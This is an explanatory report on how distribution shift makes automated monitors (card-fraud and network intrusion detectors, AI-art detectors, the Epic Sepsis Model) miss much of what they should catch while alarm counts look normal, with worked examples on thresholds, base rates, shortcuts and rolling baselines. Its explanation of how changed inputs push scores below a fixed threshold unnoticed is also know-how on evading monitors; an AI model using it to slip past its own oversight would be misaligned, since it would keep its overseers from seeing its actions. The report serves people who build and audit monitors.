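# Distribution shift and the silent failure of automated monitors

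## What is an automated monitor, and when is its failure silent?

An automated monitor is a program that gives each item in a stream a numerical score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Banks run monitors over card payments to find fraud, and network operators run them over traffic to find intrusions. Hospitals use them on scans and patient records, and companies that offer language models use them to flag dangerous requests. The builders of a monitor nearly always use past data to train the program that computes the score or to choose the threshold, and usually to do both. Conditions later change, as when customers buy different things or attackers try new methods. Researchers call this change distribution shift. The monitor may then fail silently, missing much of what its builders meant it to catch while everything its operators look at stays normal.

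### Scores, thresholds and alarms

A card fraud detector is an everyday example of an automated monitor. In the usual setup, which *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) follows, a list of numbers x describes a transaction (the amount, the terminal and so on), and a label y records whether it was fraudulent or genuine. The detector computes a risk score from x before anyone knows y. Investigators then check transactions that raised an alarm, and their findings go back into the detector's training. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, explains that the task is hard because customers' habits and fraudsters' strategies change over time, genuine transactions far outnumber frauds, and investigators can check only a small set of transactions promptly.

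Suppose a bank's monitor scores 100,000 transactions in a day, and 100 of them are fraudulent. These figures are illustrative.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Genuine | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that should raise an alarm, here 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of those items that do raise one, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that raise an alarm, 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 80 out of 1,079, or 7.4%.

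A monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate is therefore wrong in more than nine alarms out of ten. Precision equals rb / (rb + f(1 − b)), where r is recall, f is the false positive rate and b is the base rate. When b is very small, the false alarm term f(1 − b) is much larger than rb, so precision is low. Real base rates can be even smaller. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at around 0.002% of the value of all transactions in 2024 (EBA, 2025). The share of the number of transactions may differ, but if it were the same, the bank's 100,000 transactions would contain two frauds, and the monitor would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

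Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that designers of intrusion detectors overlooked this effect, known as the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022) calculated what it means for staffing in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*. On a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour, a detector that raises false alarms on 0.37% of packets would produce some 443,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alarms per analyst per hour, the network would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. The calculation treats each packet as a separate item, and Erbacher grants that the problem is milder when a detector scores whole sessions. Still, no operator can staff anything close to that, so operators have a strong reason to raise the threshold, which lowers recall.

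Erbacher also objects to accuracy, the share of all items that a monitor classifies correctly, because it mostly reflects the huge number of harmless items. The monitor in the table is 99.0% accurate, but one that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate. The names of the better measures are also used inconsistently. In the papers he reviewed, "false alarm rate" could mean the share of alarms that are wrong, the share of attacks that the detector missed, or the false positive rate. "Detection rate" usually meant recall but sometimes precision. Readers therefore have to find the formulas before they can compare two published detectors.

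The bank still has to choose a threshold, and a common rule is to fix the false positive rate in advance. For example, the bank might score 10,000 past transactions that it knows to be genuine and set the threshold at a score that exactly 100 of them exceed. These transactions are part of the monitor's reference data, the data on which its builders trained it or set its threshold. If new genuine transactions resemble the old ones, about 1% of them will raise an alarm. With 10,000 examples, chance alone will usually leave the true rate between 0.8% and 1.2%. With very few examples, the rule cannot set the rate reliably. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a paper on monitors that predict when a robot is about to fail at its task, notes that five calibration runs on a real robot could not set a 10% threshold, as expected when each run is 20% of the sample.

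More examples do not help if the new items differ from the old. In the same paper's simulations, an earlier monitor with a fixed alarm band had false positive rates from 8.2% to 23.2% across test suites. A monitor that kept learning after deployment stayed between 8.2% and 8.9%, but its rate also rose, to between 19% and 37%, under what the paper calls compound drift.

The threshold rule also uses no data on frauds, so it fixes the false positive rate but not recall. To estimate recall, the bank has to score past frauds, and the estimate holds only if future frauds score like past ones. If fraudsters change their methods but genuine customers behave as before, recall can fall a long way while the false positive rate stays at the intended 1%.

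### What can change in the data

Distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced the reference data and the process that produces the data in use. It means that the joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of input x and correct answer y, differs between the two. This distribution can be written as P(x)P(y | x) or as P(y)P(x | y), and the standard forms of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines them this way, following a 2012 paper by Moreno-Torres and colleagues.

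In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. For example, the bank's customers begin to buy more online and less in shops. This changes the mix of purchases, but each kind of purchase is as likely to be fraudulent as before.

In label shift, also called prior probability shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. For example, criminals sell a batch of stolen card numbers and the base rate of fraud doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, but the thieves use the cards in the same way as earlier thieves did. Recall and the false positive rate at a fixed threshold stay the same, since each depends only on the distribution of scores within one class. In the bank's case, precision rises from 7.4% to 13.8%, and missed frauds double from 20 to 40 a day even though the quality of the monitor has not changed.

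In concept drift, P(y | x) changes. For example, small purchases at petrol stations may be almost always genuine until thieves start using them to test stolen cards. The same x then carries a higher chance of fraud, but the detector still scores it by the old odds. The EBA press release describes a change that could have this effect. Fraud in which criminals manipulate payers is rising, while strong customer authentication, a stricter identity check, still works against the older types of fraud it was meant to stop. A manipulated customer can pass the identity check, so as this kind of fraud grows, a passed check becomes weaker evidence that the payment is not fraudulent.

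Real changes rarely take just one form. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) point out in *Characterizing Concept Drift* that P(y) cannot change unless P(x) or P(y | x) changes too, because P(y) is the average of P(y | x) over all inputs. The label shift in the bank's example roughly doubles the odds of fraud for every kind of purchase, so it also alters P(y | x). It is label shift because P(x | y) stays fixed. Webb and colleagues also give a case that fits label shift badly. A factory makes two products in equal numbers, each with a 10% chance of a defect, and then halves the defect rate of one. The overall defect rate falls to 7.5%, but the improved product's share of all defects also falls, from a half to a third, so P(x | y) changes for defective items.

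The terminology is unsettled, and "concept drift" causes the most confusion. It can mean a change in P(y | x) or, more broadly, any change in P(x, y) over time. Webb and colleagues use the broad sense. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, acknowledges the narrower scheme but also uses the broad sense, because the different changes usually occur together and a growing number of publications use the term that way. This report uses "concept drift" in the narrow sense and "distribution shift" as the general term.

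*Learning from Data Streams* (2022) adds that a change must be unforeseeable to count as drift, so hotter weather every summer is part of the concept. This condition is sensible for someone who models the weather over many years, but less useful to the operator of a monitor based on a short period of data. For instance, *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) studied Belgian card transactions from March to May 2015. If a bank chose a threshold using only those three months, December's shopping would be a distribution shift for the monitor, even though people can predict it.

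All of these definitions concern a whole stream, and a stream can shift without containing any unusual item. If online purchases rise from 30% to 60% of the total, each one may look just like thousands in the reference data. An out-of-distribution input is a single input from a source or class that the training data did not contain, such as the first payment from a new kind of terminal, and one such payment hardly alters the stream. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) treats the case of a single new example as anomaly detection, a separate problem from detecting shift. Its methods compare whole samples and cannot decide whether a particular item is out of distribution. The paper also notes that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign. Operators should worry about harmful shifts, which worsen the monitor's performance by more than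 a stated amount.

### What an alarm log can conceal

A monitor's alarm log can reflect several different situations. The monitor may have stopped running, it may be running but missing what it should catch, it may be raising far too many alarms, or it may be working well while nothing is wrong.

A flood of alarms gets attention quickly because someone has to deal with it. A stopped monitor is also fairly easy to find, at least when it normally raises hundreds of alarms a day and the log is suddenly empty. Where alarms are rare, operators can use a heartbeat, a regular signal from a program that confirms it is running but very little else. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud in which virtual machines had lost most of their network connection, but the software managing them still received their heartbeats by another route. Nothing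 triggered a repair until a customer complained. The paper defines a gray failure as one in which a system appears unhealthy to at least one of its users but healthy to its own observer.

The other two situations, a monitor that misses what it should catch and a monitor with little to find, are much harder to tell apart. The bank's monitor on two different days illustrates the difficulty.

| | Quiet day | Day of missed frauds |
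|---|---|---|
| Frauds among 100,000 transactions | 40 | 100 |
| Recall | 80% | 32% |
| Frauds that raise an alarm | 32 | 32 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 999 |
| Alarms in the log | 1,032 | 1,031 |
| Frauds missed | 8 | 68 |

The two logs differ by one alarm. If investigators checked every alarm on both days, they would find 32 frauds each time. They would notice that 32 is well below the usual 80, but a lull in fraud would explain the drop just as well as a loss of recall. The number of frauds the monitor catches is the number of transactions times the base rate times recall, and the log records only the product. Recall can also fall without any drop in confirmed frauds. If fraud rose to 250 cases on the day when recall was 32%, investigators would confirm 80 frauds, as on any ordinary day, and the monitor would miss the other 170.

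A monitor fails silently when its recall has fallen below what its users assume and nothing they look at shows it. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) formally defines a similar idea for measurements in general. A measurement is blind to a failure when its value is indistinguishable from the values it takes while the system works, and no other signal reveals the discrepancy. Bajaj calls the blindness incidental if the available data could reveal the failure but nobody has deployed the measurement that would do so, and structural if no function of the available data could reveal it. Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on what people look at as well as on the monitor. Someone who reads only the alarm log can't see the 68 missed frauds, but the failure stops being silent once the bank counts its customers' complaints.

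Other authors use the term differently. For Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, a silent failure is a single image that the classifier gets wrong with a high confidence score, so no doctor takes a second look. A monitor can have a few of these every day and still have the recall its users expect. In older work on dependable computing, a silent failure was a system that stopped producing any output, like the stopped monitor described earlier. The sense used here is closer to that of Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), who observe in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that a machine-learning system can remain available and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse. They reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on how organisations monitor such systems. Of the 78 that presented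 an approach or a tool, 45 had no formal evaluation and only nine had an evaluation in live production, so there is little evidence on how often these methods catch the problem.

No one has a good count of silent failures. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in software that serves language models, separates loud failures from silent ones, which return the normal success code and pass every standard health check. It argues that silent failures rarely appear in bug reports because most deployments can't detect them. This is plausible, but the catalogue contains only two silent entries, too few to estimate how common such failures are.

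Card fraud is a favourable case in this respect, since many victims eventually see the charge on their statement, but the information arrives late. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports delays from a real detection system: 1% of the fraudulent cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. According to *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, researchers in this field mostly diagnose drift when the detector's error rate goes up. An error rate that includes missed frauds can't be calculated until those frauds are reported. The delays also cover only frauds that somebody eventually found. If an intruder stays hidden in a network, the network's operators get no such report and may never learn that their detector missed anything.

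## Why does a monitor keep reporting normal readings after conditions have changed?

The number of alarms a monitor raises each day depends mainly on harmless items, because nearly everything in the stream is harmless. If attackers change their methods while harmless traffic stays the same, the daily count barely changes, even if the monitor now misses most attacks.

### An example with ten attacks a day

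Suppose a network monitor scores 10,000 items a day, 10 of which are attacks. The scores of harmless items follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Attack scores follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. The operator sets the alarm threshold at 2.33, which 1% of harmless items exceed, so the monitor raises about 100 false alarms a day. About 75% of attacks also exceed it, so the monitor catches seven or eight of the ten and logs about 107 alarms in total.

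The attackers then switch to a new method whose scores follow N(1,1). Only about 9% of these attacks score above the threshold. The monitor catches roughly one a day and misses nine, but the log still shows about 101 alarms.

Chance alone moves the daily alarm count by more than that. The number of false alarms among 9,990 harmless items has a standard deviation of √(9,990 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. Even before the attackers switched, most days would have had between 87 and 127 alarms.

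An operator could average the count over many days. A ten-day average has a standard deviation of only about 3, so a drop of six or seven alarms would start to be noticeable. However, this works only if harmless traffic is very stable. If harmless scores rise by just 0.025 on average, the false positive rate rises from 1.00% to 1.07% and the monitor raises seven more false alarms a day. The total then returns to its old level, and averaging over more days cannot reveal the loss.

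| | Old attacks | New attacks | New attacks, false positive rate 1.07% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | 99.9 | 99.9 | 106.9 |
| Attacks that raise an alarm | 7.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Alarms in the log | 107.4 | 100.8 | 107.8 |
| Attacks missed | 2.5 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

Investigators who checked every alarm would see confirmed attacks fall from seven or eight a day to about one. A lull in attacks would produce the same drop, as it would with the bank's monitor.

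### Why the threshold does not protect recall

Let t be the threshold, μ the mean score of attacks, and Φ(z) the share of the N(0,1) distribution below z. The false positive rate is 1 − Φ(t) and recall is 1 − Φ(t − μ). Only recall depends on μ, so fixing the false positive rate does not determine recall, as was also true for the bank. With t at 2.33, recall is 75% if μ is 3, 37% if μ is 2 and 9% if μ is 1. If new attacks score the same as harmless items, recall is 1%, equal to the false positive rate. It can be even lower if they score below the average harmless item.

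Nobody knows μ for a method that attackers have not used yet, and lowering the threshold in advance to guard against one would cause many false alarms. To catch 75% of the new attacks in the example, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.33. About 37% of harmless items score above that, so the monitor would raise about 3,700 false alarms a day.

Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, measured a similar pattern in detectors of AI-generated art. They trained five detectors on human artworks and images from two older generators, and fixed a threshold for each detector. They then tested the detectors on 10,000 other human works and 10,000 images from a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The prompts for the new images described the human works so that subjects and styles would match. The best detector's recall fell from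 99.7% to 56.8%. Its false positive rate went from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 99.7% of its alarms on the new test were correct.

Half of the images in that test were AI-made. If a monitor's incoming images had the same mix, alarms would drop by more than 40% and someone would probably notice. If only 10 of 10,000 daily images were AI-made and the false positive rate stayed at 0.3%, the same loss of recall would remove about four alarms a day, which is less than the usual variation in false alarms. The failure is therefore much harder to notice when the base rate is low.

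The detector still scored a randomly chosen image from the new generator above a randomly chosen human work about 97% of the time, so a lower threshold would have recovered much of the lost recall. But the operator would need examples from the new generator to choose that threshold. In the network example, the same figure is only 76%, and lowering the threshold causes far more false alarms.

The loss also varies widely with the source of the new items. In *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a comparison across nine collections of AI images, the recall of the detector Effort ranges from 97% on one collection to 15% on another. A stronger detector, PE-336, averages 90% but still ranges from 76% to almost 100%.

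### New cases lack the features the model learned

In the network example, the new attacks scored lower. One common reason is that a model learned to recognise particular traces of the old attacks that the new ones don't leave.

*Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) gives an example from an earlier generation of image detectors. It examines a neural network that other researchers had trained on 360,000 real images and 360,000 fakes from ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). GANs were then the usual way to make fake images. The detector recognised about 60% of the fakes from two other GANs, but only 3% to 5% of those from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator that builds an image by removing noise step by step. It still classified more than 99% of the real images in those tests correctly.

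To find the reason, Ojha and colleagues averaged the fine detail of many images and found a regular repeating pattern in GAN images that was missing from both diffusion images and real photographs. They argue that the detector learned to rely almost entirely on this pattern. Its presence or absence was enough to separate the two classes during training, so the network could classify images without learning what real photographs have in common. "Real" became what they call a sink class, which takes in everything that is not a GAN fake.

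Many monitors can miss new kinds of attack. A model trained to separate known attacks from harmless items can do well by learning only the features of known attacks, and it will then give a low score to anything without them.

Ojha and colleagues proposed using features from CLIP, a large model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, because CLIP had not been trained to separate real images from fakes. A simple linear classifier on these features raised accuracy on unseen generators by about 23 percentage points. But Thakur and colleagues built their best detector in nearly the same way, and its recall fell to 57%, so general features helped with the generators of 2023 but did not remove the problem.

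### A learned shortcut stops holding

A shortcut is a feature that happens to go along with the correct answer in the training data. For example, suppose a training set combines real photographs from the web, most of them compressed, with AI images taken straight from a generator. A detector can do well on this set by treating traces of compression as a sign of a real photograph. Once people post AI images online and websites compress them, those images have the same traces, and the detector may classify them as real.

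A shortcut can produce the numbers in the network example. If signs of an attack add 3 to the score and the shortcut feature subtracts 2, the old attacks, which never had the feature, average 3, and the new attacks, which have both, average 1. Harmless items have the feature as often as before, so the false positive rate does not change. In the bank example, a passed identity check lowers the score in the same way when criminals manipulate customers into making payments themselves.

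*Stay-Positive* (2025) argues that detectors become less effective when they associate particular patterns with real images. It proposes a training method in which only the features of fakes can affect the score. When the method constrained the whole network, accuracy on real images fell. The paper suggests that the network may have learned to treat the absence of a shortcut as evidence of a fake, and so still relied on the shortcut in another form. Even a perfect version would not help with the problem Ojha and colleagues found, because a fake from a new generator may have none of the features of earlier fakes.

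Another approach is to remove shortcuts from the data. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) made each fake from a description of a real image, so that a detector could not tell real from fake by subject. They also applied the same limits on image quality to both classes. They warn that some shortcuts may remain, and it is hard to see how anyone could rule them out, since dataset builders can only balance features that someone has thought to measure.

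### Neural networks can be confident far from their training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, give confident answers to inputs unlike anything in their training data. A ReLU network applies the function max(0, z) to the values in its hidden layers. This function consists of two straight pieces, so the network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear formula in each one.

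The proof takes an input x and multiplies it by a growing number α. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, so once α is large enough, αx stays in a single region. In that region, the score for class k is α(v·x) + a, where the weights v and the constant a depend on the class. As α grows, the class with the largest v·x outscores the others by a margin that increases without limit. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, therefore gives that class a probability that approaches 1.

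The theorem has several conditions:

- The network must be piecewise linear. This covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, as long as they use only ReLU or a close variant and standard pooling.
- No two classes may have identical weights v in the outer region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition.
- The result holds for almost every direction x, but not necessarily for all of them.
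- Inputs must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values can't, so the theorem does not directly apply to images.

The effect can still appear in images. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network trained on small photographs was 99.9% confident in some class, which took a median factor of about 8. When they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these images. The effect was milder on ordinary photographs from other collections, where average confidence was between 74% and 80%, compared with 95% on familiar images.

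A two-class monitor could give an input far from the training data a very high attack score or a very low one, depending on the direction in which the input lies. The theorem does not determine which class gets the higher score, and only a very low attack score leads to a silent failure.

Later work suggests that other networks, under more realistic changes, often behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets of images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, the predictions usually moved towards a constant, close to the best answer a network could give without using the input. For a classifier, that answer gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. Predictions probably move this way because unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later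 layers, so the network's built-in constants dominate the output. Exceptions included inputs designed to mislead the network.

A model that falls back on the rates in its training data when an input is unfamiliar may suit users of an image classifier, but the same caution can cause a monitor to miss attacks. If 0.1% of the training items were attacks, the monitor would give a strange input an attack probability of about 0.1%, which is a normal reading. If the builders had trained it on equal numbers of attacks and harmless items, the probability would be nearer 50%, and whether that raised an alarm would depend on the threshold.

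A network's design also affects its output on inputs far from the training data. Many newer networks use layer normalisation, a step that rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single such step keeps a network's average output bounded, however far the input is from the training data. The proof applies to infinitely wide networks, but small experiments with ordinary networks gave consistent results. Outputs from networks without the step continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, while outputs from networks with it soon levelled off. A monitor's score can still be confidently wrong within those bounds.

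Other researchers have tried to make classifiers less confident on inputs far from the training data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes overconfidence to using a single set of weights and takes uncertainty about the weights into account. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes that the simple version of this method only lowers confidence to some constant below 1, which may not be close to even odds. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) adds a second network and proves that the combined classifier becomes less confident as inputs move away from the training data. Even with these methods, a monitor needs a separate rule for unfamiliar inputs, because it raises an alarm when the attack score is high, not when it is uncertain.

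An ordinary network has no special response to an unfamiliar input. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) states that a network performs the same operation outside its training region as inside it, and that the answer looks no different.

### Missing and extreme inputs become typical ones

Sometimes the model still works but the data no longer reach it. Most models need a number for every input, so the software that prepares the data often replaces missing values with a typical value, such as the average or zero.

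Suppose the network monitor uses the number of failed logins, which is zero for nearly all harmless items but adds 2 to the score of a typical attack. The login server then changes its log format, and the monitor's software can no longer read the count, so it records zero for every item. Harmless items score almost exactly as before, but the mean score for attacks falls from 3 to 1. Recall falls from 75% to about 9%, even though the attackers have not changed anything.

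The failure would be easier to notice if the missing input also varied a lot among harmless items. If it accounted for half the variance in their scores, replacing it with a constant would narrow the spread enough to cut false alarms from about 100 a day to about five. The loss is hardest to notice when the input is nearly always the same except during an attack, and such inputs may be the monitor's most useful ones.

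Clipping has a similar effect on extreme values. Software often replaces any value outside the range of the reference data with the nearest limit. If the largest transfer in the reference data was 1 gigabyte, the monitor will score a 500-gigabyte theft as a 1-gigabyte transfer. Clipping is useful because extreme inputs can produce the wild scores that Hein and colleagues describe. But it also discards the evidence that something unprecedented has happened, unless the software counts how often it clips.

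### Rolling baselines absorb slow change

Some monitors compare each new value with recent ones instead of a fixed set of reference data. Health agencies look for outbreaks this way, using counts of patients with particular symptoms. One widely used family of methods is the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* defines the simplest, C1, as (Y − m)/s, where Y is the latest count and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the seven counts before it. The system raises an alarm when C1 exceeds 3.

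*FluBreaks*, a study of methods for detecting flu epidemics, notes that a short baseline insulates the detector from seasonal changes. This is an advantage, but a short baseline also insulates the detector from any other slow change. Suppose the count grows by g every day, with no random variation. The mean of the previous seven counts is then 4g below the latest one, and their standard deviation is 2.16g. C1 therefore equals 4g/2.16g, or 1.85. It never reaches 3, however large g is, because faster growth also increases the standard deviation.

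A second version, C2, leaves out the two most recent counts, which raises the result to 2.78, still too low. A third version, C3, adds up the amounts by which C2 exceeds 1 over three days and raises an alarm at 2. C3 reaches 5.3 on this perfectly steady climb, so it would catch it. It does much worse when growth is slow compared with ordinary variation. If the count varies with a standard deviation of 10 and grows by one a day, C2 is typically well below 1. After two months the count is 60, or six standard deviations, above where it started, yet each day looks much like the week before it.

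Designers can keep outbreaks out of the baseline, but their methods work best against sudden ones. *Towards cross-lingual alerting for bursty epidemic events* leaves a two-day gap between the baseline and the day it tests, so that current data do not enter the baseline. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* leaves a ten-day gap and also filters out suspected outbreaks. A rise too slow to look suspicious passes through such a filter and becomes part of what the system treats as normal.

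A rolling threshold can also keep the number of alarms steady while the monitor misses more attacks. Suppose the network monitor raises an alarm for any item that scores above 99% of the previous week's items. This rule flags about 1% of items, so it raises about 100 alarms a day in almost any conditions. If harmless scores slowly rise by 1 while attack scores remain at N(3,1), the threshold climbs from about 2.33 to about 3.33. Recall falls from 75% to 37%, but the monitor still raises about 100 alarms a day.

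A fixed baseline avoids this drawback but can still miss slow change for a while. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) added steadily growing errors to the sensor readings of four simulated robots. The detectors checked whether a model's errors in predicting the next reading were unusual compared with those from a fixed period before the drift. As the drift got faster, the detectors went from almost never catching it to almost always catching it within a narrow range of speeds, although for one robot they often raised alarms without any drift. Below that range, the change was lost in normal variation. The runs lasted only 700 steps after the drift began, so some of the slower changes might have become visible later, whereas waiting longer may not help with a rolling baseline.

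### When the failure is loud

A change is hard to miss when it pushes harmless items across the threshold. Suppose a software update raises the scores of harmless items in the network example by 1. About 9% of them then exceed 2.33, and the monitor raises about 920 false alarms a day instead of 100. When the attackers changed their method, attack scores fell by 2, but that removed only six or seven alarms. The effects differ so much because 999 of every 1,000 items are harmless.

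Gushchin and colleagues tested fake-image detectors on images altered with up to five steps of processing, such as blurring and compression. Even mild processing made the detectors much worse, largely because they classified more real images as fake. On a platform where most images are real, this failure would be easy to notice because moderators or users would soon complain.

Harmless items can also move away from the threshold. If a fault lowers every score in the network example by 0.5, false alarms fall from about 100 a day to 23, and recall falls from 75% to 57%. The drop in alarms is easy to see in the log, but operators who have spent months dealing with false alarms may well mistake it for an improvement.

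## What happened when deployed detectors met conditions they were not trained on?

The Epic Sepsis Model, a monitor used at hundreds of American hospitals, raised so many alerts when COVID-19 arrived in spring 2020 that one hospital system paused them within weeks. That failure was obvious, but a study published in 2021 showed that the model had also been failing silently there, missing two-thirds of sepsis cases since before the pandemic.

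### A surge of sepsis alerts in spring 2020

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to many hospitals, released its sepsis model in 2018. The model, a penalised logistic regression, multiplies each fact about a patient by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a risk score from 0 to 100. Hospital software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. The University of Michigan's hospitals raised an alert at a score of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended.

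*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts in four health systems and lined up the dates with each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
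| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. One week after the first case, the share of patients with an alert had already risen, but the hospitals had slightly fewer total alerts than usual because they had fewer patients.

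Nurses at Michigan noticed the change because they had to respond to the alerts. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, a news article from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, recalls that the nurses called the volume "untenable". Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

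The extra alerts may not have been wrong. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and they caution that a sicker mix of patients can explain why a larger share had alerts. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and people who come in for those rarely look septic. If none of the roughly 3,500 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share from 9% to 14%. But their absence could not have raised the total number of alerts. That required more patients with high scores, and COVID-19 brought them into hospital. More than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave went to intensive care or died.

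Even correct alerts may have helped little, because many hospitals designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* attributes Michigan's decision to false alerts, but the published counts are not enough to confirm this. In the same article, the Michigan researchers called the episode an "extreme example" and warned that many shifts are subtler.

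### The cases the model missed

The missed cases took much longer to find. Michigan researchers went back through the records of 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019. Using criteria based on those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), they found sepsis in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model had not raised an alert in time for 1,709 of these, or 67%, even though it had raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, another IHPI article, reports that only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis.

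The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a score separates two groups. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect score has an AUC of 1 and a random one 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan study found 0.63. For comparison, the imaginary network monitor still had an AUC of 0.76 after its attackers changed their method.

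The study came out in June 2021, two and a half years after the first of these admissions. All the admissions ended before the pandemic, so COVID-19 cannot explain the misses.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. The company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before they use the model. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

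The point about the threshold is a fair answer to the complaint about false alarms, but not to the one about missed cases. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more sepsis. It would also have left the AUC unchanged, since the AUC does not depend on the threshold chosen. Identifying the 183 patients was a real benefit, though they made up only 7% of the sepsis cases.

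### Misses that came from the definition of sepsis

The low AUC was probably due more to how sepsis was defined than to distribution shift. Singh told IHPI that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic identified its training cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. It also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment.

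Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much this mattered. In 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, they looked for the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they treated as the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians placed such an order before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

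| Scores included | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before clinicians showed any suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did well only when the test included scores from after sepsis had become apparent. Before clinicians suspected sepsis, which is when a warning would help most, it did slightly worse than chance. Part of the decline may be because hospitals have little data on a patient early in a stay.

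The result in the first row also suggests that the move to a new hospital was not the main problem. When late scores counted, the model separated the two groups at Michigan at least as well as Epic had reported, even though Epic had trained it on data from three other organisations. Its weakness before diagnosis probably already existed when Epic finished it.

### How much shift contributed

Differences between hospitals still had some effect. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65. Nearly all the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance, even though the model's weights were the same everywhere. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom describes a comparison of nine hospitals between 2020 and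 2022 in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other conditions in very sick patients.

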